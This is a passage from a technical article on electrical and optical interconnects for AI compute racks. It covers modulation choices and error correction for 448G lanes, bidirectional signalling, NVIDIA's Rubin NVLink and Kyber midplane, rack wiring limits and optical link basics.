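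Kuschnerov, Matuz and colleagues (2025), in *448Gb/s native O/E modulation format for AI compute networks*, estimated the receiver's power block by block for Huawei. They assumed that PAM6 runs at 80% of PAM4's symbol rate:

- The converters between analogue and digital signals need no extra resolution, so PAM6 gains the whole benefit of the lower rate.
- The main equaliser does 50% more work per symbol for PAM6, or about 20% more per second.
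- The sequence detector does twice the work per symbol, or about 60% more per second.

The savings in the converters outweigh the other differences, so PAM6 is slightly better overall. This estimate is preliminary and depends on assumed complexity figures.

PAM6 is also harder to test. Engineers test links with pseudo-random sequences from shift registers, which rely on finite fields. The size of a finite field must be a power of a prime number, and six is not. At the Ethernet Alliance event, the instrument maker Keysight said companies still had to agree on test patterns and on how to map bits to PAM6 symbols.

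### Error correction and its delay

A format with more raw errors needs stronger forward error correction. Current high-speed Ethernet uses a code that adds 30 check words to every 514 data words, with ten bits in each word. The decoder can locate and repair up to 15 wrong words per block. The check words add about 6% more bits, and they add delay because the receiver must collect a whole block before correcting it. At 425 Gb/s, one block takes about 13 nanoseconds to arrive. Recent systems also interleave four blocks to spread a burst of errors across them, and four blocks take about 50 nanoseconds to arrive on a single lane.

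Stronger codes repair more errors for more bits and more circuitry. Kuschnerov and colleagues compare several, each judged by how many raw errors it can reduce to one in a thousand trillion:

| Code | Extra bits | Tolerable raw errors | Circuit complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's standard code | 5.8% | 2.2 in 10,000 | 1 |
| Longer code of the same kind | 12.1% | 11 in 10,000 | 5.8 |
| Two codes in layers | 7.4% | 7.3 in 10,000 | 0.5 |

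Redundant bits raise the symbol rate, which cancels part of the reduction gained by using more voltage levels. Adding 6% to a PAM6 lane at 425 Gb/s moves its Nyquist frequency from 85 to 90 GHz, where Molex's connectors fail. Liu and colleagues mention coded modulation as an alternative. It puts the redundancy into extra voltage levels, so the symbol rate stays the same, but the receiver needs a more complicated detector.

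A decoder can also repair more errors if the receiver gives it an estimate of how reliable each bit is. This soft decoding does not work end to end over a link with retimers, because a retimer passes on only the bits themselves, without the estimates. Kuschnerov and colleagues therefore rule it out for the main code. One option Klempa and colleagues list is to give each stretch of the link its own small inner code, which adds 1.5% to 6% to the number of bits sent.

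At the 50 to 200 nanoseconds per link mentioned earlier, decoding could add up to 400 nanoseconds to a transfer within a rack, which crosses two links. That is less than a thousandth of the one to two milliseconds that Xu and colleagues assumed for a typical exchange in tensor parallelism. The delay matters much more when GPUs exchange many small messages and each has to wait for the previous one. It could roughly double the time for a message that takes a few hundred nanoseconds today.

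### The clash with optical links

Optical links at 448 Gb/s are moving towards PAM4. Suppliers can already provide the parts. In March 2026 MACOM announced amplifiers for driving optical modulators, and their bandwidth of more than 120 GHz is enough for PAM4 at this rate (MACOM, 2026). Kuschnerov and colleagues estimate that PAM6 would need about 3 dB more signal than PAM4 in an optical link, or 1.5 dB more with a stronger error-correcting code. PAM4 is also less affected by stray reflections from dirty fibre connectors.

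If the electrical lane uses PAM6 and the fibre uses PAM4, a chip in the module must decode the incoming PAM6 symbols into bits and encode those bits again as PAM4, at a symbol rate 25% higher. This rules out linear modules, which save power by leaving out that chip and using the amplified incoming waveform to modulate the light directly. For this reason, Broadcom warns in its part of Liu and colleagues' presentation that linear pluggable modules will not be possible at 448G if the electrical side moves to PAM6 or PAM8.

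The conflict is less serious where the copper path is short. If a chip and an optical engine are a few centimetres apart in the same package, PAM4 may work for both the electrical and the optical signal. Keysight described the realistic scenario as PAM4 for co-packaged optics and PAM6 for co-packaged copper. One SerDes could support both formats, since Altera has shown a receiver architecture that handles PAM4 and PAM6 at 224 Gb/s and expects to extend it to 448 Gb/s. However, Kuschnerov and colleagues want a single format for copper and fibre, as in earlier Ethernet generations, to avoid needing translation chips everywhere.

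### Who wants what, and when

In a talk covered by Converge Digest's *OIF 448*, Tad Hofmeister, who works on Google's machine-learning hardware, doubted that 448G links would work with PAM4 and asked the industry to choose quickly between PAM6 and PAM8. Hofmeister's main concern was that AI chips are running out of room for lanes at the edge of the package, so each lane urgently needs to carry more data, even if new connectors cannot accept older plugs.

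Cathy Liu of Broadcom, the OIF's vice president, told Gazettabyte that PAM4 may suit short paths while longer ones need PAM6 or PAM8. Liu also argued against switching back to PAM4 as soon as connectors improve, because a format with more levels would make the next doubling of the rate easier. Nathan Tracy of TE Connectivity, the OIF's president, said that the cut-off frequency of the channels members tested had risen from 75–80 GHz in October 2024 to nearly 100 GHz. Tracy thought a reach of at least a metre might be possible but "not a slam dunk".

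The standards are years behind the demand. The OIF started projects for module links and long-reach links in February 2026, but as of March it had not chosen a modulation for either. IEEE 802.3, the committee that writes the Ethernet standard, began work after a call for interest that March. Its July project request, given in Lusted (2026), *400 Gbps per lane Signaling Study Group Closing Report*, covers electrical links and fibres of up to 500 metres. It schedules the first formal ballot for September 2028 and completion for September 2029. The agenda for an August meeting (IEEE 802.3, 2026) still included contributions on both PAM4 and PAM6. A February draft from the storage industry association SNIA, *COM Parameters for 400G AI Copper Interconnects* (2026), also leaves the choice open, with separate test parameters for PAM4, PAM6 and PAM8.

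Chips may arrive before the standards, since a company that controls both ends of a link does not have to wait for them. MediaTek told investors that its 448G SerDes was roughly half complete, according to *MediaTek sees SerDes 448G as copper's final battleground* (Liu, 2026), an August DIGITIMES report. Wang and Venkataraman had asked suppliers for a complete 448G solution that Meta could power on in 2027, a date that now looks early.

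Predictions about modulation have been wrong before. *The Path to 200 Gbps Serial Links* (Rajendiran, 2021) summarises simulations of long 224G links that the SerDes designer Alphawave ran in 2021. PAM6 met the error target on both test channels and PAM4 did not. Alphawave judged PAM6 the feasible choice for long reach on those channels, but said it would prefer PAM4 if makers of packages, boards and cables could cut the signal loss enough.

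The OIF's long-reach and medium-reach specifications for 224G both use PAM4, according to Telecompaper's *OIF issues 224G electrical interconnect specifications under CEI 6.0 standard*. One trade-off was a shorter reach, with the target for copper cable falling from two metres to one. Simulations that reject PAM4 at 448G may likewise be out of date by the time products ship, but connectors have further to improve this time. They have to pass 106 to 112 GHz, and the usable range of those on the market in 2024 ended at around 80 GHz.

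### Sending in both directions at once

Sixteen voltage levels would bring a 448G lane back to the 56 GHz Nyquist frequency of today's 224G lanes, but with a noise penalty of 14 dB. Simultaneous bidirectional signalling (SBD) carries the same total per wire pair at the same frequency with only four levels. In today's links, each pair carries data one way, so a connection needs one pair to send and another to receive. With SBD, both chips send over the same pair at the same time. Each sends 224 Gb/s at 112 GBd, which keeps the Nyquist frequency at 56 GHz, and the pair carries 448 Gb/s in total.

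When both chips send at once, the voltage at each end of the pair is the sum of the outgoing and incoming signals. Each chip generates its own outgoing signal, so it can subtract that signal to recover the incoming one. Gigabit Ethernet has worked this way over ordinary office cable since 1999, at 125 million symbols per second. A 224G lane sends symbols about 900 times faster.

The transceiver has to start subtracting its own outgoing signal in analogue circuitry, before the receiver converts the voltage into numbers. After 40 dB of loss, only about 8 of the sender's 800 millivolts remain in the highest-frequency part of the incoming signal. A seven-bit converter, the resolution in MediaTek's simulations, divides its range into 128 steps. If that range had to cover the full 800 millivolts, each step would be about 6 millivolts, and the incoming signal would change the reading by only about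 one step. The transceiver therefore sends a copy of its outgoing signal through a small circuit that imitates the wire, and subtracts the result from the voltage on the real pair.

This removes most of the outgoing signal but not its echoes from solder joints and connectors, because the circuit that imitates the wire cannot reproduce them all. An echo from a connector 30 cm away returns after about 3 nanoseconds, or more than 300 symbols later at 112 GBd. A digital filter has to estimate the size and delay of each echo, subtract it, and adjust as the cable warms up or ages. Each echo it tracks increases the link's power use.

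By Molex's figures, PAM4 needs a signal-to-noise ratio of about 19 dB to keep errors to one bit in 40,000. As a rough calculation, if the incoming signal has lost 40 dB, the leftover echo must be at least 59 dB weaker than the outgoing signal, or about one part in 900 of its voltage, even with no other noise. With 20 dB of loss, one part in 90 would be enough. Two-way signalling therefore gets harder as the link gets longer. An ordinary link avoids this problem because the echo of its outgoing signal stays on a different pair from the incoming signal.

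SBD also worsens crosstalk between neighbouring pairs. Designers of ordinary links keep sending pairs apart from receiving pairs, so a strong outgoing signal rarely runs next to a weak incoming one. With SBD, every pair sends and receives, so each receiver picks up strong outgoing signals from neighbouring pairs at the same end. The chip can also cancel this near-end crosstalk, because it has the data its other transmitters are sending, but it needs another filter for each neighbour.

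The OIF has left two-way signalling for later. Broadcom's slides in Klempa and colleagues recommend starting with ordinary PAM formats before turning to two-way signalling and other advanced methods. A specification would have to ensure that echo cancellers from different companies work across connectors from many suppliers. Optical modules normally carry each direction separately, so a module would also need circuitry to separate the two directions before converting them to light.

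### What "400G" means in NVIDIA's Rubin

NVIDIA controls both ends of its NVLink connections and the cables between them, so it can avoid those difficulties. According to SemiAnalysis, the Rubin GPU's NVLink has 36 custom "400G" SerDes links and twice the bandwidth of Blackwell's. The "400G" label could suggest that NVIDIA has already built the 448G lane that the standards bodies are still debating.

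NVIDIA has published two bandwidth figures for Rubin's NVLink, the 3 TB/s per GPU given earlier and 3.6 TB/s per GPU (260 TB/s for the 72 GPUs in a rack) on its NVLink page. Both count the two directions together. The higher figure is 14.4 Tb/s each way, or exactly 400 Gb/s for each of the 36 links. The lower figure would give about 333 Gb/s per link.

Each link could reach 400 Gb/s in each direction with either one wire pair per direction, each carrying a true 400G lane, or two pairs that each carry 200 Gb/s both ways at once. Both arrangements use 72 pairs per GPU, as many as Blackwell's 36 lanes in each direction, so we can't tell from the bandwidth figures which one is used. A true 400G lane with PAM4 would need a frequency of about 106 GHz, while two-way signalling would stay at 53 GHz.

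Limited evidence suggests that the switch links in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack use two-way signalling. *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 3*, on the Korean technical blog valley.town, says that NVIDIA doubled the SerDes speed per link through bidirectional signalling, halved the number of ports on each switch chip and kept the chip's total throughput the same. Notes by Sun list the network cards in the same rack with ordinary 200G PAM4 SerDes. Connector technology also makes one-way signalling less likely, because a one-way lane would have to cross a whole rack at 106 GHz, and in late 2025 the industry had only begun to show co-packaged copper that passes 100 GHz.

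So "400G" most likely counts both directions of a wire pair, 200 Gb/s each way. NVIDIA's tables count Blackwell's NVLink the same way, which makes it look twice as fast. Each Rubin GPU still gets twice the bandwidth through the same number of wires, but Rubin does not show that copper can carry a 448G lane in one direction across a rack.

### From 448G to 896G

Wang and Venkataraman described two ways for Meta to reach 448 Gb/s per wire pair. The first keeps lanes one-way and moves to PAM6 or PAM8, but packages, boards, cables and connectors would all have to improve first. The second keeps PAM4 and makes lanes two-way at 56 GHz, where existing copper already works. To reach 896 Gb/s, Meta would combine two-way signalling with PAM6 or PAM8.

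| Signalling | Total per wire pair | Nyquist frequency |
|---|---|---|
| PAM4, one-way (today) | 212.5 Gb/s | 53 GHz |
| PAM6, one-way | 448 Gb/s | 89.6 GHz |
| PAM4, two-way | 448 Gb/s | 56 GHz |
| PAM6, two-way | 896 Gb/s | 89.6 GHz |
| PAM8, two-way | 896 Gb/s | 74.7 GHz |

Adopting two-way signaling first only postpones the need for better copper by one generation. An 896G link would also have both difficulties at once. With PAM6, the leftover echo would have to be about 4.4 dB weaker than with PAM4, and the incoming signal would lose more strength because of the higher frequency.

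A one-way lane at 896 Gb/s looks much harder still. In projections included in Liu and colleagues, Keysight puts the lane's Nyquist frequency at about 170 GHz with PAM6, and describes 120 GHz as the limit of what engineers currently know about electrical channels. Keysight tentatively expects the first chips in 2028, which seems optimistic because Ethernet's standard for half that rate is not due until 2029.

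Two-way signalling can double a pair's capacity only once, because a wire has only two directions. Any further growth per pair has to come from more levels or higher frequencies. At 56 GHz, a two-way link loses as much signal per metre as a one-way link, and the leftover echo uses up some of the margin, so its reach is at best the same as today's and probably a little shorter.

Two-way PAM4 and one-way PAM6 can both get 448 Gb/s from a pair, but PAM4 needs frequencies only up to about 56 GHz, while PAM6 needs about 90 GHz. On TE Connectivity's figures, a metre of cable loses about 10.5 dB at 56 GHz and 14.5 dB at 90 GHz. PAM6 also has a noise penalty of 4.4 dB, so two-way PAM4 has an advantage of more than 8 dB over one metre, which leaves room for imperfect echo cancellation. That is a strong reason to adopt two-way signalling first in racks with cables of a metre or more.

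## How many chips a copper rack can join

Engineers can also get more bandwidth by adding wire pairs. Each new pair takes up room at the edge of the chip, in the connectors at the back of the tray and in the wiring between trays. NVIDIA has added very few. By Finn's figures, the P100 GPU of 2016 had 32 NVLink pairs for sending and 32 for receiving, and Blackwell has 36 of each. Bandwidth still grew more than elevenfold, because the rate per pair rose from 20 to 200 Gb/s.

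### The edge of the chip

SerDes circuits sit along the edge of a chip because a fast signal from the middle would have to be routed past everything around it. Arithmetic units can fill the whole area, so a chip twice as long and twice as wide has room for four times the arithmetic but only twice the links. Chipmakers cannot keep enlarging the chip, since the machines that print chips expose at most 26 by 33 mm at once. A die (a single piece of silicon) of that size has about 120 mm of edge, which the links to other GPUs share with the connections to memory and the CPU.

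Arithmetic speed is still growing faster than NVLink bandwidth for low-precision numbers. The Rubin GPU has about 3.5 times Blackwell's speed on 4-bit and 8-bit numbers but only twice its NVLink bandwidth, according to *Vera Rubin*, a SemiAnalysis article by Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026). Speed on 16-bit numbers rose only 1.6 times, so whether arithmetic outpaces bandwidth depends on the number format that developers train with. Rubin keeps Blackwell's layout of two full-size dies and eight stacks of memory, but NVIDIA moved the NVLink circuits onto a small separate chip, or chiplet, at one end of the package. This leaves more of the main dies free for arithmetic.

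NVLink does not yet need much of a chip's edge. In *448G Signaling for AI*, a presentation by the chip designer MaxLinear, Ling and Ramesh (2025) estimate that a 448G SerDes moves about 1.8 Tb/s per millimetre of edge, counting both directions. They assume it takes up as much room as a 224G circuit does now, which implies about 0.9 Tb/s per millimetre at 224G. Blackwell's 14.4 Tb/s of NVLink bandwidth would then occupy about 16 mm, roughly a seventh of one die's perimeter.

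Fitting enough SerDes along the edge of the die is harder for switch chips because they do little except move data. Ling and Ramesh consider a chip with 32 ports of eight 448G lanes each, or about 115 Tb/s in each direction. Its SerDes would need 128 mm of edge, more than the largest possible die has.

### Many slow lanes instead of a few fast ones

Designers can get more bandwidth from the same edge with slower but much narrower lanes. UCIe (Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express) is a standard for such links between chiplets in one package. One UCIe module has 64 lanes in each direction, each running at 12 Gb/s, and takes up 0.39 mm of edge. That comes to 3.95 Tb/s per millimetre, over twice the density of the 448G SerDes. At that density, Ling and Ramesh's switch chip would need 59 mm of edge instead of 128 mm.

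Slow lanes are small and efficient because they are so short. A signal loses almost no strength over 2 mm of copper, so the receiver needs no elaborate equaliser. The data wires are easy to keep to the same length, so a separate wire can carry the clock. Ling and Ramesh put the energy at about 0.25 pJ/bit, compared with roughly 1 pJ/bit for the extra drivers, amplifiers and converters of a fast analogue connection within the package. NVIDIA's link between a CPU and a GPU on the same board also has many simple wires with their own clock. It covers slightly longer distances and uses 1.3 pJ/bit, according to Finn.

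This approach does not work across a rack. A Blackwell GPU would need 600 lanes of 12 Gb/s in each direction, instead of 36 faster ones, to match its NVLink bandwidth, and a tray of four GPUs would need 4,800 connections at its back edge. Keeping hundreds of wires the same length is also far harder over metres than over millimetres.

Wide links can therefore only carry data to another device in the same package, which must send the data on another way. MaxLinear proposes a separate chiplet that holds either the fast SerDes for a copper cable or the circuits for an optical link. With copper, the chiplet still uses several picojoules per bit to drive the cable, and the rack still needs the same number of wire pairs. But the main chip needs about half the edge and gives off less heat there.

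### Counting the wires in a rack

Each Blackwell GPU needs 36 lanes in each direction for its 7.2 Tb/s, or 72 wire pairs. The 72 GPUs of an NVL72 therefore need 5,184 pairs, which form the cable spine at the back of the rack.

Every pair runs from a GPU to a switch chip, so the total number of pairs is proportional to the number of GPUs and to the bandwidth of each. Doubling both quadruples the total. Vallis (2025), in the AMD tutorial *Scaling Fabric Technologies for AI Clusters*, calculates this increase from 5,184 pairs for 72 GPUs to 20,736 for 144 GPUs with twice the bandwidth each. The table extends the calculation to 288 GPUs and to two-way signalling, at 200 Gb/s per lane.

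| GPUs | 7.2 Tb/s each way, one-way lanes | 14.4 Tb/s each way, one-way lanes | 14.4 Tb/s each way, two-way signalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 5,184 pairs | 10,368 pairs | 5,184 pairs |
| 144 | 10,368 pairs | 20,736 pairs | 10,368 pairs |
| 288 | 20,736 pairs | 41,472 pairs | 20,736 pairs |

Connectors at the back of each tray limit how many of these pairs a rack can hold. Wang and Venkataraman estimate that about 1,024 pairs fit in one rack unit, a slot 48 mm high in the racks that Meta uses. The connectors share the space with the power clip, the couplings for cooling liquid, guide pins and an opening for air. They note that liquid cooling let engineers pack so many chips into a rack that the tray edge became the bottleneck.

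In an NVL72, each of the nine switch trays connects to 576 pairs, a little over half of Meta's figure. Doubling the bandwidth with one-way lanes would raise that to 1,152, as would doubling the number of GPUs without adding switch trays. Adding switch trays would put fewer pairs through each tray's connectors, but it would make the rack taller and the cables longer. Rubin avoids the extra pairs by using two-way signalling, and Finn says the cable spine had no room for more cables.

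### Why short links make dense, hot racks

Copper links reach only one to two metres, which limits the space the chips can occupy. Vallis calculates that 26 trays of 48 mm each span 1.25 metres, not counting the distance the signal travels inside a tray. Engineers cannot spread a larger domain over more floor space, so they have to fit more GPUs into the same volume.

Each Rubin GPU also uses more power than its predecessor, with a limit of 2,300 watts, compared with 1,000 to 1,400 for Blackwell, according to Chu and colleagues. Seventy-two Rubin GPUs at that limit draw about 166 kW, not counting CPUs, switches or pumps. Operators can choose an 1,800-watt setting with relatively little loss of performance.

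Many data centres could not power and cool even the first such racks, which draw more than 100 kW. For these customers NVIDIA also sold Blackwell as the NVL36x2, which divides the 72 GPUs between two racks. Rubin comes only in the single-rack version.

Power delivery also takes up space and adds weight. NVIDIA's 2025 prototype of its next rack drew 600 kW and needed a second rack beside it for power and cooling, according to Lockwood. At the 54 volts that today's racks use, 600 kW requires about 11,000 amperes, so the copper bars that carry it have to be thick. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA offers a preview of what's next for gigawatt-scale AI factories*, these bars weigh 200 kg per rack, and an 800-volt supply makes them unnecessary. At 800 volts, the current falls to about 750 amperes.

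Wiring also adds weight. An NVL72 already weighs about 1.5 tonnes, and Vallis lists rack weight, transport, vibration and access for repairs among the limits on larger domains. Cables are slow to install and prone to faults. Chu and colleagues call the cables inside Blackwell's compute trays the main point of failure in assembly. NVIDIA removed these cables from Rubin's trays but kept the cable spine between trays. It says removing them cut the assembly time of a tray from two hours to five minutes.

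### From 8 GPUs to 72

NVIDIA's first scale-up domain was a single server, the DGX-1 of 2016, with eight P100 GPUs. Each GPU had four links, too few to reach the seven others directly, so some transfers needed two hops. In 2018 NVIDIA put switch chips between the GPUs. The DGX-2 had 12 of these chips and 16 GPUs, and any two GPUs could exchange data at the full rate of their links. Later servers went back to eight GPUs, which remained the standard through the H100 generation.

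The jump to 72 GPUs came with Blackwell in 2024, when NVIDIA extended NVLink from one server to a whole rack. This required a cable spine, and liquid cooling so that the GPUs could sit close enough together. Most Blackwell GPUs have gone into these racks, although NVIDIA still sells eight-GPU servers.

Rubin did not enlarge the NVLink domain. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reported in November that Rubin racks were running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud, and that the first production shipments had brought in nearly $20 billion in one quarter. The largest NVLink domain that customers can buy in volume therefore still has 72 GPUs, more than two years after NVIDIA announced the first domain of that size.

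NVIDIA's product names make the number of chips per rack seem to grow faster than it does. The company originally called the Rubin rack NVL144, counting the two dies in each package, and went back to NVL72 in December 2025. It described its next rack as connecting "576 Rubin Ultra GPUs", which meant 144 packages with four dies each. The name NVL576 now refers to a different system, with eight racks of 72 packages each.

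### Kyber and its midplane

NVIDIA planned its 144-package rack, called Kyber, for Rubin Ultra, the more powerful version of Rubin due in the second half of 2027. *Nvidia* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026), another SemiAnalysis report, describes the version of Kyber that NVIDIA showed in March 2026. In it, 36 narrow upright blades with four GPUs each replace the compute trays. Twelve switch blades at the back hold 72 switch chips. Each GPU has 72 wire pairs, one to each switch chip.

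Kyber thus needs 10,368 pairs, twice as many as an NVL72. NVIDIA replaces the cable spine with two midplanes, rigid circuit boards that the compute blades plug into from the front and the switch blades from the back. Each midplane carries 5,184 pairs, as many as a whole NVL72 spine. Older servers often use midplanes too, but theirs need holes to let cooling air through. ServeTheHome points out that Kyber's can be solid because liquid cools the entire rack.

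A midplane greatly reduces assembly work. A cabled version would need more than 20,000 cables and weigh at least 30% more, according to *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, a report by 龙 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. That count is about twice the number of pairs, so it may be based on one-way lanes or include other connections.

Circuit boards, however, lose far more signal than cables. By Vallis's figures, 12 inches of ordinary board lose about 15 dB at today's lane rate, nearly as much as two metres of cable. A metre of it would lose 50 dB, more than the 40 dB budget for the whole link. Kyber's midplane therefore needs short traces and unusually good insulators. Even so, the switch chips connect to it through cables above their own boards.

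Fitting thousands of pairs into one board also takes many layers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) summarises trade analyses that describe a board of nearly a square metre with 78 layers, made by pressing together three stacks of 26. The traces are no more than 25 micrometres apart, and their impedance has to stay within 5% of its target so that signals do not reflect.

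Manufacturers must drill holes through the layers of a circuit board to connect them. Tom's Hardware's *China's AI hardware push is moving beyond GPUs to the PCBs* reports that these holes are now 30 to 40 times as deep as they are wide, up from about 20 times. A drill bit may wear out after fewer than 200 holes in the new materials, compared with about 2,000 in older ones.

A defect in one inner layer can ruin the whole board. If each layer had a 1% chance of a fatal defect, about 82% of 20-layer boards would work, but only 46% of 78-layer boards. Makers can test the smaller stacks before pressing them together, so real yields don't follow this simple calculation, but they still fall as layers are added.

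### The reported delay

In early July 2026, SemiAnalysis said that problems in making the midplane had delayed Kyber by more than 12 months, to 2028. NVIDIA told Tom's Hardware only that "Our roadmap is intact", without saying whether it meant the original schedule or a revised one. Li (2026) reported the statement as a denial in *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*. In *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*, Tu (2026) cited suppliers in Taiwan who thought the problem was unlikely to change NVIDIA's chip plans or market position.

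SemiAnalysis also said that NVIDIA had dropped its fallback, the NVL72x2, which would have joined two current racks back to back with copper. Large cloud companies had objected to its unusual design and to the work of maintaining two linked racks as one machine. SemiAnalysis said NVIDIA had also cancelled the four-die Rubin Ultra package and kept a smaller two-die version.

Links inside a package are short and wide, so a four-die package can connect twice as many dies as a two-die package through the same 72 wire pairs, though each die gets half the bandwidth to the rest of the rack. With two dies per package, a Kyber rack would join 288 dies instead of 576.

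The claim of a delay to 2028 rests on one firm's sources, but later reports also suggest that the original midplane was too ambitious. In November 2026, SemiAnalysis said that SpaceX was developing its own 72-GPU rack, called Kessel, with an 84-layer midplane in place of cables. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX develops its own ‘Kessel’ rack-scale system featuring 72 Nvidia Rubin GPUs* compares this with 156 layers for Kyber. The Kyber figure is twice the earlier one of 78, and neither report explains the difference.

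SemiAnalysis calls Kessel a "mini Kyber". It has half as many GPUs as Kyber and needs half as many wire pairs, so the board needs fewer layers and should be easier to make, although it requires a more expensive insulating material. The question, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Is Taking More Control Of Nvidia Hardware, SemiAnalysis Says*, is "whether this smaller version can make the midplane practical".

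On 1 December 2026, NVIDIA announced Kyber Galaxy, a cableless system for satellites that it designed with SpaceX. Despite the Kyber name, it connects 72 Rubin GPUs. It may well be the same project as Kessel, though NVIDIA's announcement does not use that name. The Straits Times' *Nvidia debuts space supercomputer amid scrutiny of Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that it weighs about half a tonne, a third as much as the rack on the ground, and that a launch is planned for 2027.

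If Kyber Galaxy works, 72 GPUs will fit in far less space than they occupy now, which would shorten the distances copper has to cover. That would not prove that a midplane for 144 packages is practical. No rack with that many packages is on sale, and the earliest date for one is the second half of 2027 under NVIDIA's original plan, or 2028 according to SemiAnalysis.

### One rack or two

A working midplane would bring copper close to another limit, the number of wire pairs each switch chip can support. For any two GPUs to communicate at full speed through one switch, every GPU must connect to every switch chip. Each of Rubin's switch chips has 144 pairs at 200 Gb/s each way, so it can connect to at most 144 GPUs with one pair for each, and Kyber uses all 144 pairs.

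Patel and colleagues say that companies in NVIDIA's supply chain have explored an NVL288, which would join two adjacent Kyber racks through a copper backplane. This would add up to 20,736 copper pairs. Connecting all 288 GPUs directly would also require a switch chip with twice as many ports. Suppliers expected Rubin Ultra's switch chip to have the same bandwidth as Rubin's, but SemiAnalysis thought doubling it would be more logical. NVIDIA has not announced an NVL288, and the system would depend on the Kyber midplane.

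Instead of a larger switch chip, a rack can use a second layer of switches, as in a scale-out network. The first layer must then use half of its ports to connect to the second, so it needs twice as many chips. The second layer needs as many chips as the original single layer. In Vallis's example of 144 GPUs, adding a second layer triples the number of switch chips and adds 20,736 pairs, which doubles the wiring.

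Designers can use fewer of these wires by giving the upper layer less bandwidth, or by linking several small domains directly to one another. Vallis describes one such layout in which the links between domains have a third of the bandwidth available inside each domain. The larger group is then no longer joined at full speed, so the software has to keep its heaviest exchanges within one domain.

The number of chips a copper rack can join depends on what its designers give up. NVIDIA's LPX rack, which runs trained models on chips licensed from the company Groq, joins 256 chips over copper without switches. According to Patel and colleagues, each chip connects directly to the 15 others in its tray through a circuit board, and to only one chip in each of the other 15 trays.

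Two-thirds of each chip's lanes therefore stay within the tray, and the backplane needs only 8,160 pairs. Each tray still has 1,020 pairs at its back edge, almost exactly what Meta fits into one rack unit. Data for most chips in other trays must pass through an intermediate chip. The LPX can also extend over copper to four racks, using cables with retimers and lanes of only 100 Gb/s. Each chip has four lanes for this, or 0.4 Tb/s in each direction, half of what a Blackwell GPU gets from its scale-out network.

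The maximum number of chips that copper can join therefore depends on how much bandwidth each chip must have to all the others. At 14.4 Tb/s per GPU through a single layer of switches, one rack joins 72 GPUs today and could join 144 if manufacturers can make the midplane. Two adjacent racks could in principle join 288, but only with a better switch chip, tens of thousands of wire pairs and customers willing to run two racks as one machine.

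## Optical links: how they work and what they cost

Glass fibre can carry a fast signal across a data hall, so optical links let a scale-up domain extend beyond one or two racks. Copper still connects the chips inside a rack because each conversion between voltage and light uses power, costs money and adds parts that can fail. These drawbacks matter most for scale-up links, which carry far more data than the scale-out network.

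### From voltage to light and back

Most optical links today start and end in pluggable modules. *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Nishball and Xie (2026), puts the distance from a switch chip to the module at 15 to 30 cm. A SerDes sends the signal over this distance as a voltage, and a digital signal processor (DSP) in the module recovers the bits. A driver circuit then feeds them to a modulator, which varies the brightness of a steady laser beam. With PAM4, the light has four levels of brightness.

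The light travels through the fibre to a second module. There a photodiode turns it into a small electric current, an amplifier turns the current into a voltage, and another DSP removes the distortion. The signal then crosses a second stretch of copper to the receiving chip. An optical link of this kind therefore contains two copper links, each with its own loss and equalisation.

Modulators come in several designs. A Mach–Zehnder modulator splits the beam between two paths and uses a voltage to change the speed of the light in them. When the two halves meet again, they reinforce or cancel each other. This design is easy to control but takes up about 12,000 square micrometres. A microring modulator is a tiny loop of silicon beside the main light path. The loop draws in light of one wavelength, and a voltage shifts that wavelength, so the laser's light either passes by or enters the loop.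 A ring takes up only 25 to 225 square micrometres, and NVIDIA has chosen rings for its co-packaged switches.

Heat shifts the ring's wavelength too. By Patel and colleagues' figures, a change of 2 °C moves it by 0.14 nanometres, and a shift of 0.1 nanometres is enough to ruin the signal. An optical engine beside a working chip has to work at temperatures from 15 to 85 °C (Huang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026, *Co-design of Silicon Microring Modulator beyond 200 Gb/s per Lane*). Every ring therefore needs a small heater and a control circuit to hold it at the right wavelength. Some links avoid modulators by varying the light source itself, which may be a VCSEL (a laser that shines out of the face of a chip) or a microscopic LED.

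### Why fibre loss hardly depends on the data rate

A copper wire carries a signal at the signal's own frequencies, whereas an optical link sends data through a fibre by varying the brightness of light. Many of these links use infrared light with a wavelength of 1,310 nanometres and a frequency of about 229,000 GHz. Varying its brightness at 53 GHz spreads its frequencies by 53 GHz to either side. Doubling the data rate doubles the spread, but the resulting band is still less than 0.1% of the light's frequency, and glass absorbs nearly the same share of light across that band.

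Kohli and Teissier put the loss in optical fibre at less than 0.3 dB per kilometre. Over 30 metres, about the longest link they expect in a scale-up domain, the fibre loses less than 0.01 dB, compared with about 10 dB for one metre of thin copper cable. Most optical loss comes from connectors and from the points where light enters or leaves a chip. Huang and colleagues put the combined loss from connectors and fibre at 4 to 6 dB in standard links of 100 metres to two kilometres.

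A higher data rate still makes the two ends of the link harder to build. The modulator and photodiode must respond faster, and a faster receiver lets in more noise, so it needs more light or more signal processing. Huang and colleagues find that optical links at 200 Gb/s per lane still need equalisation and error correction. Fibre also spreads out the symbols because different wavelengths travel at slightly different speeds, but these links use narrow-band lasers, so the spreading matters only over kilometres.

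Delay limits the size of an optical domain more than loss does. Light takes about 5 nanoseconds per metre of glass, so a 30-metre link adds 150 nanoseconds to a transfer that now takes a few hundred nanoseconds inside a rack.

### More fibres, more wavelengths, faster signals

The simplest way to add capacity is to attach more fibres. Fibres normally sit 127 micrometres apart, so about eight fit along a millimetre of the chip's edge. If half send and half receive, each at 200 Gb/s, that millimetre carries 0.8 Tb/s in each direction. Patel and colleagues estimate 0.4 Tb/s for a 224G SerDes, so one row of fibres with one wavelength each only doubles the density. Manufacturers are working on 80-micrometre spacing and on fibres with several cores. They can also stack fibres in rows if the light enters through the face of the chip instead of its side. Each fibre has to line up with its channel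 on the chip to within a fraction of a micrometre, and workers still do much of this alignment by hand, so every added fibre raises the risk of a faulty part.

One fibre can also carry several wavelengths at once. Eight wavelengths at 200 Gb/s each give 1.6 Tb/s, and commercial systems offer eight or sixteen wavelengths. A Blackwell GPU would need 36 fibres in each direction with one wavelength per fibre, but only five with eight. Engineers must then build lasers that produce all the wavelengths reliably.

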